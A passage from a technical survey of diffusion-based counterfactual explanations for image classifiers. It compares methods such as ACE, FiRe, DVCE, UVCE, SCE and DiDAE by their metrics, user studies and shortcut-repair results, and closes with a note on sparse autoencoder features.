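3. Add noise to the result and denoise it again. Before each step, replace everything outside the mask with an equally noisy version of the photograph.

The final image is identical to the photograph outside the mask.

This stage also affects the scores. FID compares the counterfactuals with the photographs they were made from, and the two share most of their pixels. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore propose sFID, which edits one half of the photographs and compares the results with the other half. For smile edits, ACE lowered FID from DiME's 3.17 to 1.27. It lowered sFID only from 4.89 to 3.97, so much of the apparent gain in realism came from leaving pixels unchanged.

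Jeanneret and colleagues write that ACE beats DiME on every CelebA measure whichever distance it uses, but in their own results, ACE with the ℓ₁ distance (the sum of absolute differences) changed 3.20 attributes on the age task, compared with 3.13 for DiME. They also report a success rate of at least 95% in all experiments. In a later comparison, another group measured 84.3% for smiles and 77.5% for age when ACE used the squared (ℓ₂) distance, and above 96% on both tasks when it used the ℓ₁ distance.

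### Deciding in advance where the edit may go

ACE finds its mask after the attack, whereas *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion (2025)* chooses the region first and lets a latent diffusion model change only that part of the image. The paper argues that the background contributes adversarial components to the gradient, and that removing them allows more attack iterations before the image degrades. However, fixing the region can hide spurious features. If the region covers a crab but not the sand around it, the edit can't show that the classifier depends on the sand.

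*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes several other recent methods. FastDiME replaces DiME's complete denoising with the one-step denoised estimate. When editing smiles, it had a slightly worse FID than DiME (4.18 against 3.17) but changed fewer other attributes. RCSB restricts edits to selected regions. MaskDiME recomputes the region at each step from the classifier's gradient, so the region can move as the image changes. LDCE works in the latent space of a latent diffusion model, and TiME guides the edit with text. Both need conditioning beyond the classifier under study, so Zeng and colleagues don't regard them as direct competitors.

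FiRe itself (August 2026) gives up the denoising trajectory altogether. Early in an ordinary guided run, the image is noisy enough to change a lot, but the changes spread over the whole picture. Late in the run they stay local, but large changes are no longer possible. FiRe picks one level in between and stays there:

1. Mix the photograph with noise, 60% photograph and 40% noise.
2. Predict the clean image in a single step. A separately trained network does this, using a method called Pixel Mean Flow, a relative of flow matching. Flow matching trains a network to move samples from noise to images along paths that need few steps.
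3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss on the clean image and backpropagate it to the noisy one.
4. Update the noisy image at the same noise level, and return to step 2.

The loop runs at most 15 times and stops as soon as the target class has a probability p of at least 0.85. After the first update, the strength of the guidance depends on both the progress of the loop and the classifier's confidence:

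```
strength at update k = 0.02 · k/14 · (0.85 − p) / 0.85
```

At the halfway point (k = 7), with the target class at 40%, the strength is about 0.005. With the target class at 80%, the strength would be about 0.0006, so an edit that has nearly succeeded changes little from then on.

FiRe uses two masks. For both, it finds the pixels with the strongest classifier gradient (the top 5% for smiles, 12% for age) and keeps only the largest connected patch. The mask for the noisy image accumulates these patches over the run, so a half-finished smile stays editable. The mask for the visible image follows the current patch and has soft edges. If a decision depends on two separate places, such as the eyes and the mouth, the visible image can therefore show changes to both at once only if the soft mask covers both.

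The next table gives results for smiles on CelebA-HQ face images of 256 by 256 pixels. "Other attributes" is the average number of labelled attributes that changed with the edit. "Output shift" is the COUT score, which measures how far the classifier's output moves from the old class to the new one. Higher is better.

| Method | FID | sFID | Other attributes | Output shift | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
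| DiME | 18.10 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 0.65 | 97.0% |
| TiME | 10.98 | 23.8 | 2.97 | 0.63 | 97.1% |
| LDCE, with text | 13.6 | 25.8 | 2.44 | 0.34 | not given |
| ACE, ℓ₁ distance | 3.21 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 0.55 | 95.0% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 0.83 | 98.9% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 17.9 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 99.9% |

The methods at the bottom score similarly on sFID and flipped decisions. The clearest difference is that RCSB moves the classifier's output much further than FiRe does. Zeng and colleagues attribute FiRe's smaller shift to its early stop, which keeps the first sufficient edit. Their test only partly supports this, because removing the early stop raised the shift from 0.62 to 0.66, still far below RCSB's. It also worsened FID from 1.98 to 3.47.

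A second ablation compared ways of using the one-step predictor. Editing along a denoising trajectory gave an sFID of 42.2 and flipped 90.3% of decisions. Staying at one noise level improved these to 30.2 and 95.2%, and adding FiRe's masks improved them further to 24.3 and 99.9%. Fixing the noise level therefore helps but is far from sufficient, and the results depend on the level chosen. With 20% noise, only 87.3% of decisions flipped, and with 80% noise, FID rose to 12.6.

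FiRe's strongest claim is its speed. It produced 1,000 edited faces in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, with about an eighth of the arithmetic operations. MaskDiME comes largely from the same research group, which ran both methods on the same hardware. The comparison excludes the 20.4 hours needed to train the one-step predictor for CelebA on four processors, and every new dataset needs its own predictor. If MaskDiME can reuse an existing diffusion model, FiRe has to edit roughly 100,000 faces to make up for that training time.

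Zeng and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where the edit removes a pacemaker that a classifier could use as a shortcut. FiRe had the best FID on these images (17.4 against 22.0 for MaskDiME), and both methods flipped every decision. Each of FiRe's tasks is a two-way decision on one kind of image, so the results don't show whether refinement at one noise level could turn one ImageNet animal into another.

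### From a chimpanzee to a gorilla

DVCE does attempt that. One of its examples starts from a photograph that a ConvNeXt classifies as "chimpanzee" with a confidence of 0.88, and the target class is "gorilla". The diffusion model receives no class label. Guided sampling has 200 steps, and the edit proceeds as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 100.
2. Have the diffusion model predict the mean μ and variance Σ of the next, slightly cleaner image, together with the denoised estimate x̂₀.
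3. Have the ConvNeXt read x̂₀, and compute the gradient of its log-probability for "gorilla" with respect to the noisy image. Cone projection then replaces this with a nearby direction from a robust classifier. Call the result g.
4. Compute the gradient d of the ℓ₁ distance between x̂₀ and the chimpanzee photograph.
5. Scale both gradients to length 1 and combine them:

```
u = 0.1 · g/‖g‖ − 0.15 · d/‖d‖
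```

6. Shift the mean by Σ · ‖μ‖ · u, draw the next image, and return to step 2 until no noise is left.

The generated image keeps the photograph's overall structure, and the ConvNeXt classifies it as a gorilla with 0.98 confidence. When the target is "orangutan" instead, the image generated from the same photograph reaches 0.99.

The pull towards the photograph has a larger weight (0.15) than the push towards "gorilla" (0.1), yet the animal changes because the pull is spread evenly over the image, while the push can be concentrated on the animal. The pull is even because the gradient of the ℓ₁ distance with respect to x̂₀ has the same size for every colour value that differs from the original, however large the difference. Suppose the classifier's gradient is spread evenly over a tenth of the values, those of the animal's face, and ignore the effect of the backward pass through the denoiser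 on both gradients. With n colour values in total, each value in the face gets a push of 0.1/√(0.1 · n), or about 0.32/√n, against a pull of 0.15/√n, so the push is stronger in the face and the pull is stronger everywhere else. Under these simplifications, the edit survives only if the classifier's gradient is concentrated on less than about 44% of the values.

Scaling the gradients to a fixed length lets DVCE use the same two weights for all images and classifiers, but it also keeps the push toward the target class as strong at a probability of 0.98 as at 0.10. DVCE therefore keeps adding gorilla features after the decision has flipped, so the picture shows a gorilla that the classifier recognizes with high confidence, which takes more than the smallest change needed to flip the decision. FiRe instead stops early to keep the change small.

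The starting step controls how much the image can change. When Augustin and colleagues edited a kite into a bald eagle, the classifier's confidence in the new class was 0.90 from step 50 and 0.98 from steps 100 and 150. When they edited a Siamese cat into an Egyptian cat, it was 0.76 from step 50 and 0.99 from steps 100 and 150. They chose to start halfway through the steps because starting later, with less noise, leaves too little room for features of the new class, and starting earlier changes the photograph too much.

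### How people judged the ImageNet edits

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with Blended Diffusion and with a method that raises the target probability by changing pixels directly, within a limited distance of the original photograph. A method that hardly changes the photograph would otherwise get a good FID, so they divided the classes into two sets, edited photographs from the first set into similar classes from the second, and compared the results with real training photographs from the second. Unedited photographs score 41.5 on this test. Twenty volunteers, all researchers in machine learning and related fields, also marked which of 44 edits showed meaningful features of the target class, which looked realistic, and which were subtle but understandable.

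| Method | FID | Confidence | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 17.6 | 0.932 | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| Pixel changes | 25.6 | 0.945 | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 27.9 | 0.825 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

DVCE has the best FID, but the volunteers found Blended Diffusion more realistic. FID and the volunteers' ratings measure different things, and a photograph that the method barely changed looks realistic whatever the target was. For example, 80% of the volunteers found Blended Diffusion's edit from a siamang (a kind of gibbon) to a gorilla realistic, but only 20% saw features of a gorilla in it.

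People judged only about a third of DVCE's pictures realistic, which is low for a method that relies on a diffusion model for realism. The comparison used only an adversarially robust ResNet-50, because the pixel method works only for robust classifiers, so it did not test cone projection. For ordinary classifiers such as the ConvNeXt, the only evidence is example pictures and their printed confidences.

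DVCE's edits towards "tench", a kind of fish, added human hands and faces, because many training photographs of the class show an angler holding the fish. Edits towards "great white shark" added the bars of diving cages, and edits towards "bee" added flowers without any bee. For "tiger cat", the Swin transformer and the ConvNeXt both responded to the face of a tiger. The training photographs of that class include tigers, even though "tiger" is a separate class. DVCE can show these associations because it has no mask, so the classifier's gradient can change any part of the image. However, the cages and hands appeared most consistently for the robust ResNet-50, and only in some of the edits for the other two networks.

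### Editing through Stable Diffusion

DVCE's diffusion model and its robust classifier are specific to ImageNet. The counterfactuals that Augustin and colleagues make with DiG-IN need neither, and so they call them universal visual counterfactual explanations, or UVCEs. UVCEs share the caption, the null-text inversion, the object mask and the gradient through the whole sampling run with the group's neuron counterfactuals. What differs is the picture from which the search starts:

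1. A simple text replacement puts the name of the target class into the caption in place of the original one.
2. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the new caption, but with the cross-attention maps from the reconstructed photograph inserted in its layers.
3. Twenty updates of the starting noise and the text inputs raise the classifier's confidence in the target class.

Step 2 matters because changing one word in a prompt usually changes the whole picture. Early in sampling, the maps largely determine the layout, so reusing them keeps the scene in place while the object changes. The caption also has to describe the background, as in "an image of a koala hanging on a tree". If it mentioned only the koala, the map for "koala" could also cover parts of the tree, and the mask would include them.

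Step 3 uses the same objective as the neuron counterfactuals, with two changes. The log-probability of the target class replaces the neuron's activation, and the penalty applies to the background instead of the object, so the object's colour and shape can change freely. DVCE's ℓ₁ distance penalizes every changed value, which favours small changes of texture. This is probably one reason why UVCEs are better than DVCEs at changing geometry, such as turning a church into a mosque. But like any region fixed in advance, the mask limits what can change. For example, a UVCE can't add a diving cage around a shark, at least not far from the shark, even if the classifier would respond to it.

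In a second user study, 30 volunteers compared the two methods on 30 edits between similar ImageNet classes, both made for an ordinary ViT-B.

| Question | DVCE | UVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Changes mainly the class object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Is the better counterfactual | 18.1% | 59.5% |

In the remaining 22.5% of comparisons, the volunteers rated the two equal. The study drew its examples at random from more than 3,000, but it left out every case in which either method failed to reach a confidence of 0.8, so it doesn't show how often each method fails. The methods also use different diffusion models. DVCE's was trained on ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, while UVCE uses Stable Diffusion, which works at 512 by 512 and was trained on a far larger collection. Some of UVCE's lead on realism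 may come from its better diffusion model.

### What the classifier adds to a UVCE

In a DVCE, the diffusion model is never given the word "gorilla". In a UVCE, the word is in the prompt, and Stable Diffusion has often drawn the animal before the classifier has any influence. Augustin and colleagues show the image from step 2, before any optimization, for two edits. When they changed "Walker hound" to "redbone", another breed of dog, the classifier's confidence in "redbone" was 0.00 at this step. When they changed a cabbage into a cauliflower, the confidence was 0.02, the fingers in the photograph were blurred, and there was no proper cauliflower. After the 20 updates, the confidence was 0.99 in both cases, so the prompt alone was not enough. The classifier's contribution is the difference between the starting and final images, which readers can't see if a UVCE is shown without its starting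 image.

They also made UVCEs of the same photographs with four different guiding classifiers: the ViT-B, two ConvNeXts, and EVA02-L, a large vision transformer that classifies 90.05% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. The images could differ strongly between classifiers, although all four started from the same prompt. This is some evidence that the classifier influences the edit even for networks this large. But it isn't a measurement, and different gradients would lead the optimizer to different pictures even if none of them showed what the classifier relies on.

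The same settings worked on photographs of birds, cars, food and faces. For faces, the classifier was CLIP choosing between two descriptions, such as a man "smiling" and a man "looking sad", and the person was still recognizable after the edit. These results are examples without scores, so readers can't compare them with FiRe's and ACE's scores on face benchmarks.

The method typically fails when the segmentation is wrong, because the penalty then protects the wrong part of the photograph. Replacing the class name can also change the picture so much that 20 updates don't bring it back. Augustin and colleagues made images of a brown bear and an American black bear from one photograph of an ice bear. Both starting images had lost the layout of the photograph, and the optimization restored it for one bear but left the other in a different scene.

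UVCEs are perhaps most useful for explaining mistakes, where the target is the correct class. For example, CLIP classifies some stone bridges labelled "viaduct" as "steel arch bridge". Editing two such photographs towards "viaduct" raised the confidence in that class from 0.00 to 0.99 for one and from 0.18 to 0.99 for the other, while the confidence in "steel arch bridge" fell from 0.99 and 0.82 to 0.01 for both. The edits mainly changed the shape of the arch. Augustin and colleagues conclude that CLIP separates the two classes by the arch, a more specific diagnosis than the confusion over the class name that they found by comparing CLIP with a ConvNeXt.

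Some of the few images that EVA02-L misclassifies were also edited towards their labelled class. Their captions already contain that class, so there was no word to replace and only the classifier's gradient could guide the edit. The edits still reached high confidence in the labelled class. Comparing the photographs with their edits suggested that most of the errors weren't really errors, because either the photograph contained several objects or the label was wrong.

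## Do these counterfactuals show what the classifier uses?

An edited photograph can flip a classifier's decision without showing what the decision depends on, as DiME's unguided edits did for some faces. The scores most papers report don't test for this.

### What the usual scores reward

Most papers report the *flip rate* (the share of edits that the classifier assigns to the new class), a realism score (usually FID) and the distance between the edited image and the original. That distance is often the ℓ₁ distance between pixel values or LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the activations that two images cause in a pretrained network and matches human perception better than ℓ₁ distance does.

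Suppose a text-to-image model, without using the classifier, replaces the cat in each photograph with a dog and leaves every pixel outside the animal unchanged. Almost any accurate classifier will label the edited pictures "dog", the pictures look real, and their distance from the originals is modest. This method does well on all three scores, but it would produce the same pictures for every classifier, including one that relies on grass to recognize dogs.

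Each score also has its own weaknesses. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a nine into a seven (*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, 2023). One result was almost indistinguishable from the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and one, made with a generative model, looked much more plausible. The network gave all three a high probability of being a seven, so the flip rate is no help in choosing among them.

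FID compares sets of images, so it can't judge a single explanation. A small distance between an image and its counterfactual isn't always good either. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) consider a face on the classifier's boundary between "smiling" and "serious". A faint change to a combination of unrelated pixels may be enough to flip the decision, but a clear change to the mouth, though larger, would be much easier to understand. Bender's group has since dropped both FID and LPIPS from its evaluations, as Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*.

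### Seven classifiers on ImageNet

DVCE had shown only example pictures for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, reimplemented its main parts, the denoised estimate and cone projection, and measured their effects. They edited 50 validation photographs from each of six classes, each towards 11 target classes, using all four combinations of the two parts switched on or off. Across seven classifiers, this produced 92,400 edits.

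Two of the classifiers were an adversarially robust ResNet-50 and a network trained on noisy images. Four were ordinary: AlexNet (an early convolutional network), a ConvNeXt, a Swin transformer, and SimCLR, whose features are trained without labels. The last was an untrained AlexNet with random weights.

To test whether the flips were meaningful, Väth and colleagues also gave each edited image to the other trained classifiers. The table covers the six pairs of similar classes, such as cheetah and leopard, and all figures are percentages of edits. "Flipped" is the share that the classifier under study assigned to the target class, and "Others agree" is the range of that share across the other classifiers. The last two columns were calculated from the reported changes when cone projection was removed.

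| Classifier | Flipped | Others agree | Flipped, no cone | Others agree, no cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84 | 66–76 | 84 | 65–76 |
| Trained on noisy images | 99 | 36–57 | 95 | 5–30 |
| AlexNet | 99 | 32–43 | 98 | 3–10 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 28–54 | 83 | 1–20 |
| Swin transformer | 90 | 30–64 | 71 | 1–28 |
| SimCLR | 45 | 7–20 | 57 | 1–3 |
| Random weights | 0 | 14–23 | 0 | 0–4 |

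For the ConvNeXt, 95% of the edits flipped the decision, but no other classifier recognized the target class in more than 54% of them. Väth and colleagues conclude that the edits for most classifiers were largely adversarial examples. They add that this isn't necessarily a flaw in the method, since it may show that the classifiers rely on features that don't really define the class. Agreement between classifiers can't show which explanation is right because, as with MACO's pictures, other classifiers may also miss the target class when an edit changes a feature that only one classifier uses.

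The untrained network comes close to the control that cone projection needed, which replaces the explained classifier's gradient with a meaningless direction. Its gradients contain no information about leopards, yet with cone projection the other classifiers assigned 14% to 23% of its edits to the target class, compared with at most 4% without it. The robust classifier and the diffusion model can therefore produce the target class by themselves in a noticeable share of cases. Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every edit that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This would remove all the untrained network's edits, but a trained classifier may well assign a leopard that the robust network produced to the target class, and that edit would be kept.

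The untrained network also had the lowest LPIPS of all seven (0.26) and nearly the same FID as the trained AlexNet (1.18 against 1.16). So neither score could be used to tell a trained network from an untrained one.

The denoised estimate was necessary for ordinary modern classifiers. Without it, the share of flipped decisions fell from 95% to 37% for the ConvNeXt and from 90% to 35% for the Swin transformer, while the robust and noise-trained networks hardly changed. Edits toward distant classes, such as turning a cheetah into a pizza, also worked badly. The ConvNeXt still classified 72% of these edits as the target class, but the other classifiers did so for only 12% to 23%. All these figures are averages, and results varied a lot between the six original classes, so small differences in the table mean little.

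### Does an edit transfer to a copy of the classifier?

A fairer judge would share the classifier's shortcuts but not its exact weights. In their paper on desiderata, Bender and colleagues construct one by distillation, training a new network from different starting weights to reproduce the classifier's outputs. The *non-adversarial rate* is the share of successful edits that also flip this copy:

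```
non-adversarial rate = edits that flip both networks / edits that flip the classifier
```

A shortcut affects the classifier's outputs on many images, so a copy trained to match those outputs should learn it too. But a pattern that exploits the classifier's exact weights should fail on the copy.

Their other demands adapt requirements that William Swartout and Johanna Moore set for the explanations of expert systems in 1993. An explanation should be understandable, which they take to mean that the edit changes few features. It should also be sufficient, meaning that several edits of the same photograph reveal different features. Let Δ list how much an edit changes each named feature, such as the 40 labelled face attributes in CelebA:

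```
sparsity  = 1 − (average of the other changes) / (largest change)
diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)      for two edits of one photograph
```

If hair colour changes by 4 and the other attributes by 1 on average, the sparsity is 0.75. Two edits that change the same attributes in the same proportions have a diversity of 0, and two perpendicular edits have a diversity of 1.

Their method, SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer), is designed to meet all these demands. Like ACE, it backpropagates through a few denoising steps, but the gradient comes from a smoothed, distilled copy of the classifier. After every update, it restores the original pixels in regions where changes aren't needed. It also blocks directions used in earlier edits of the same photograph.

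The next table compares SCE with three earlier methods on a ResNet-18 that recognizes smiles. In the second task, the researchers pasted a copyright tag into a corner of each photograph and made its opacity correlate with smiling, so the classifier learned to use the tag. All values are percentages.

| Task | Method | Flipped | Non-adversarial | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | ACE | 99.0 | 98.0 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
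| Smile | DiME | 100.0 | 91.0 | 73.0 | 42.4 |
| Smile | FastDiME | 100.0 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 38.8 |
| Smile | SCE | 81.0 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 72.9 |
| Smile with tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| Smile with tag | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Smile with tag | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Smile with tag | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 |

On ordinary smiles, most flips transfer for every method. With the tag, DiME still flips 88.5% of decisions, but only about one flip in eight transfers, so about 11% of its attempts change both networks. On tissue slides from Camelyon17, where the classifier had learned to associate a hospital with cancer, DiME flips 93.0% of decisions, and 44.6% of those flips transfer. SCE flips only 53.0%, but all of its flips transfer.

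The measure may favour SCE, which follows the gradient of one distilled copy and is then tested on another. A high non-adversarial rate also doesn't guarantee a meaningful edit, because adversarial patterns can transfer between networks trained on the same data. In the group's own later tests on a blond-hair task, SCE's rate was 96.5%, but many edits in a random sample covered the faces with mask-like shapes and textures instead of changing the hair.

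### Repairing the classifier with its own counterfactuals

If an edit reveals a real shortcut, it should help to remove it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) turns this into a test. It first appeared in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). A Clever Hans predictor, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture, gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

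1. Edit each training photograph until the classifier assigns it to another class.
2. Have a teacher compare the two images and decide whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class (a true counterfactual) or only something correlated with it (a false one).
3. Add the false counterfactuals to the training set under their original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

When a "blond" classifier's training set contains hardly any blond men, editing an image of a blond woman towards "not blond" sometimes produces a blond man. The hair is still blond, so the teacher keeps the label, and the edited image adds a blond man to the training set. By contrast, removing the granulosa cells around an ovarian follicle changes it from the growing to the primordial type by the standard that experts use, so that edit counts as a true counterfactual.

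The teacher can be a person, an "oracle" network trained on data without the false correlation, or a program that checks the edit against segmentation masks. The validation images usually contain the same correlation, so validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop. CFKD instead uses *feedback accuracy*, the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as true.

The final score is the *gain*, which compares accuracy before and after the repair on test images without the false correlation:

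```
gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)
```

A gain of 50% means that the repair halved the error rate. In the desiderata experiments, the gain on the copyright-tag task was 69.6% with SCE's edits, 37.8% with ACE's, 8.3% with FastDiME's and 3.0% with DiME's. The methods' non-adversarial rates follow the same order. On the tissue slides, DiME's edits made the classifier slightly worse (−3.8%), although DiME had the highest flip rate.

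The gain depends on accuracy on real images, so realistic-looking edits can't raise it unless they teach the classifier something useful. But edits can be useful without showing what the classifier uses. Pasting random backgrounds behind the animals, for example, would also help a classifier that relies on backgrounds, without explaining anything about it. A suitable control is to generate extra training images with the same diffusion model while ignoring the classifier. Bender and colleagues use such a baseline in the CFKD study and report that CFKD outperformed the alternatives on five datasets. The gain also depends on the teacher, and an oracle teacher contributes knowledge that the explanations don't contain.

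### DiDAE and the railway tracks

CFKD normally needs a verdict on every edit and hours of computation to make the edits. DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoder), which Bender, Kunz and colleagues published in October 2026, makes both much cheaper and can search for a shortcut that nobody has named. It works in the representation z that a fixed pretrained encoder, such as CLIP, computes from an image. A dictionary supplies directions in this space, which can be sparse autoencoder features. If v is one of these directions and c is its current strength in the image, the edit is

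```
z′ = z + (c′ − c) · v
```

where c′ is the smallest or largest strength that the feature reached on a set of validation images. A diffusion decoder, trained to generate images from the encoder's representations, then turns z′ into a picture. It reuses the noise that reproduces the original photograph, which carries over details such as pose and layout.

The main case is a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, trained on the ordinary ImageNet photographs. It is a *linear probe*, a single weighted sum of the outputs of DINOv3. The dictionary was a public one with 6,144 features of CLIP, so the features came from a different network than the one the probe reads. Simply looking for the feature that dominated these photographs led to one called "trains", which doesn't separate the two classes. Bender and colleagues therefore ranked the features by intervention:

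1. Approximate the probe's score as a weighted sum of dictionary features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining features are the candidates.
2. For each photograph and candidate, move the feature to the end of its range that should push the decision towards the other class. Skip the edit if the approximation predicts no flip.
3. Decode the edited representation into a picture.
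4. Give the picture to the real probe. Count a *verified flip* only if the decision changes and CLIP's representation of the new picture confirms that the feature moved in the intended direction.

Only four features had any verified flips. The top one, "bin", changed the body of the car, so it was legitimate evidence for the class. "Tracks" was second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti was third. Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported graffiti as a spurious feature of ImageNet's freight cars in 2023, which supports the ranking, but the tracks were a new finding. The image pairs also showed that "tracks" was too broad a name, because the feature represents a central view down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the picture. The edited pictures often contain no car, and the probe classifies the empty track as a freight car.

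The first author acted as the teacher and marked the tracks as spurious, and the researchers then ran one round of CFKD. They divided the test images into four groups by class and by whether tracks were visible, and weighted the groups equally. Average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a 21.6% reduction in error.

This is a small change measured on few images. Before the repair, the probe misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one passenger car would have raised the average by about 1.5 points, more than the reported improvement. The edits also often recompose the entire scene, so they are far from minimal. A probe with two possible answers has to classify an empty track as one of the two kinds of car, so this result doesn't show that tracks often mislead it on photographs of passenger cars.

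An experiment with a known answer gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained a probe to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using only fireboats with a visible water jet and lifeboats without one, so that it would learn to rely on the jet. The jet ranked first, with 444 decision flips predicted by the approximation, of which 92 passed verification. A feature automatically named "hertfordshire" ranked second with 309 predicted flips, but only 4 passed. Repairing the probe raised average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement came from images without a jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, as expected if the repair weakened the shortcut.

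DiDAE never computes a classifier gradient. The classifier influences which feature moves and in which direction, but it can't shape the pixels, so the search can't directly produce an adversarial pattern aimed at the classifier's weights. Avoiding the gradient also makes DiDAE fast. It produces about 14 edited faces per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE, although both need a generative model trained in advance. Because a direction has the same meaning for every image, a teacher can also judge whole directions instead of individual pictures. Judging directions worked as well as an oracle on a simple synthetic dataset, but on blond hair it lowered the gain from 32.7% to 20.9%.

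In these tests also, the method with the higher non-adversarial rate did not always have the higher gain. On blond hair, DiDAE's edits had a lower non-adversarial rate than SCE's (82.7% against 96.5%) but a higher gain (35.5% against 23.4%). An older method that moves every image along a single direction had a rate of 95.4% and a gain of only 5.0%. On the synthetic dataset, SCE had the higher gain, at 90.6% against DiDAE's 77.0%.

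The main risk is that DiDAE can find only what its dictionary contains. If a DINOv3 probe relied on something that CLIP barely represents, or that the dictionary spreads over many features, the ranking could miss it. The decoder also determines what appears alongside a feature, which may be why asking for more "tracks" removes the car. The check in step 4 guards against some of this, but because it uses CLIP, it can confirm only that CLIP's feature changed, not that a person would see the intended change.

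### Plausible edits and the classifier's own reasoning

Altmeyer and colleagues object to every method that relies on a generative model for realism. Such a method shifts the task of learning what the data look like from the classifier to the generator, so an edit can look right for reasons unrelated to the classifier. They call an edit *plausible* if it could come from the real distribution of the target class, and *faithful* if it could come from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. To sample from the learned distribution, they start with a random image and repeatedly adjust it to raise the target logit, adding a little noise each time. They measure an edit's unfaithfulness as its average distance from these samples.

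ECCCo searches, without a generator, for an edited image that the classifier assigns to the target class with a high target logit and low predictive uncertainty, and that stays close to the original. The result looks plausible only if the classifier has learned what the class looks like, so an implausible result is a reason to distrust the classifier.

For a large ImageNet classifier, though, this definition would probably produce unreadable patterns again, like those from pixel optimization. As with the sand neuron, which picture is better depends on whether an explanation should cover all inputs or only photographs. Using a generator is one way to restrict the images to photographs.

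This reply doesn't remove the objection, because a generator can mislead even among realistic images by choosing one plausible edit over another. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, make the same complaint about recent diffusion-based methods and let the classifier choose the destination. Let z be the classifier's last-layer features for a photograph, and let s(z) = w · z + b be the target class's logit minus the original one's. They move z straight towards the boundary between the classes and beyond it:

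```
z_k = z − 2k · s(z) / ‖w‖² · w     so     s(z_k) = (1 − 2k) · s(z)
```

(The formula as printed in the paper omits one division by ‖w‖.) At k = 0.5, the two classes are tied, and at k = 1, the difference between their scores has the same size but the opposite sign. A trained generator turns each z_k into an image, showing how the photograph changes as the decision shifts. But the generator is trained to produce realistic images, so it still determines how the new features look. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the usual loss that keeps the edit close to the original, the generator began to produce adversarial examples.

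Planted shortcuts answer the objection most convincingly, because the researchers know what the classifier uses. The copyright tag and the water jet show that methods with a diffusion model can expose such a feature and help remove it. Ranking the features again for a fireboat probe trained on unfiltered photographs would be a useful control. If the water jet still came first by the same margin, the ranking might reflect the dictionary and the decoder more than the planted shortcut. There is also little evidence on what people learn from these edits. Bender and colleagues list a blinded study of unselected counterfactuals from every method as future work.

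## Do diffusion models make units of large models readable again?

Diffusion models do this to some extent. In the most direct test available, people found pictures from a guided diffusion model clearer than MACO's pictures of the same features of a large modern network. Zhou and colleagues ran this test to evaluate their own sampler, EnergyDPS. They had only four raters and didn't check whether the concept a rater saw was the one that excites the feature. Their network, a large convolutional member of the DINOv3 family, was also trained on photographs without labels, so it is not a classifier.

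### Sparse autoencoder features as targets

A neuron in a large network often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the activations h at one position in the picture, turns them into a longer list z, and rebuilds h from z:

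```
z = Top-k( W_E · h + b_E )
ĥ = W_D · z + b_D
```

Top-k keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimizes the squared reconstruction error. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each entry, called an *SAE feature*, tends to represent one recurring pattern in the activations. Its activation is a differentiable function of the image, so it can serve as the unit a(x) in any of the methods described so far.

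Zhou and colleagues used a variant called a transcoder, whose encoder also takes input from neighbouring positions. They trained it on layer 20 of the network's stage 2, with one million ImageNet photographs and k = 64, until it accounted for 85% of the variance in the activations. The features don't capture the other 15%, so even perfect pictures of all of them would leave part of the layer unexplained.

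A feature has one activation at each of 16 by 16 positions, and the sampler needs a single number. The researchers combined the largest activation with the average:

```
a(x) = 0.3 · max + 0.7 · average of the positive activations
```

If the feature reaches 20 at one position and is zero elsewhere, a(x) is about 6.1. If it reaches 20 over a quarter of the picture, a(x) is 9.5. The score is therefore higher when the feature appears in many places or at a large size. Even so, Zhou and colleagues found that the score gave steadier guidance and fewer repetitive textures than the maximum alone.

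### How EnergyDPS makes its pictures

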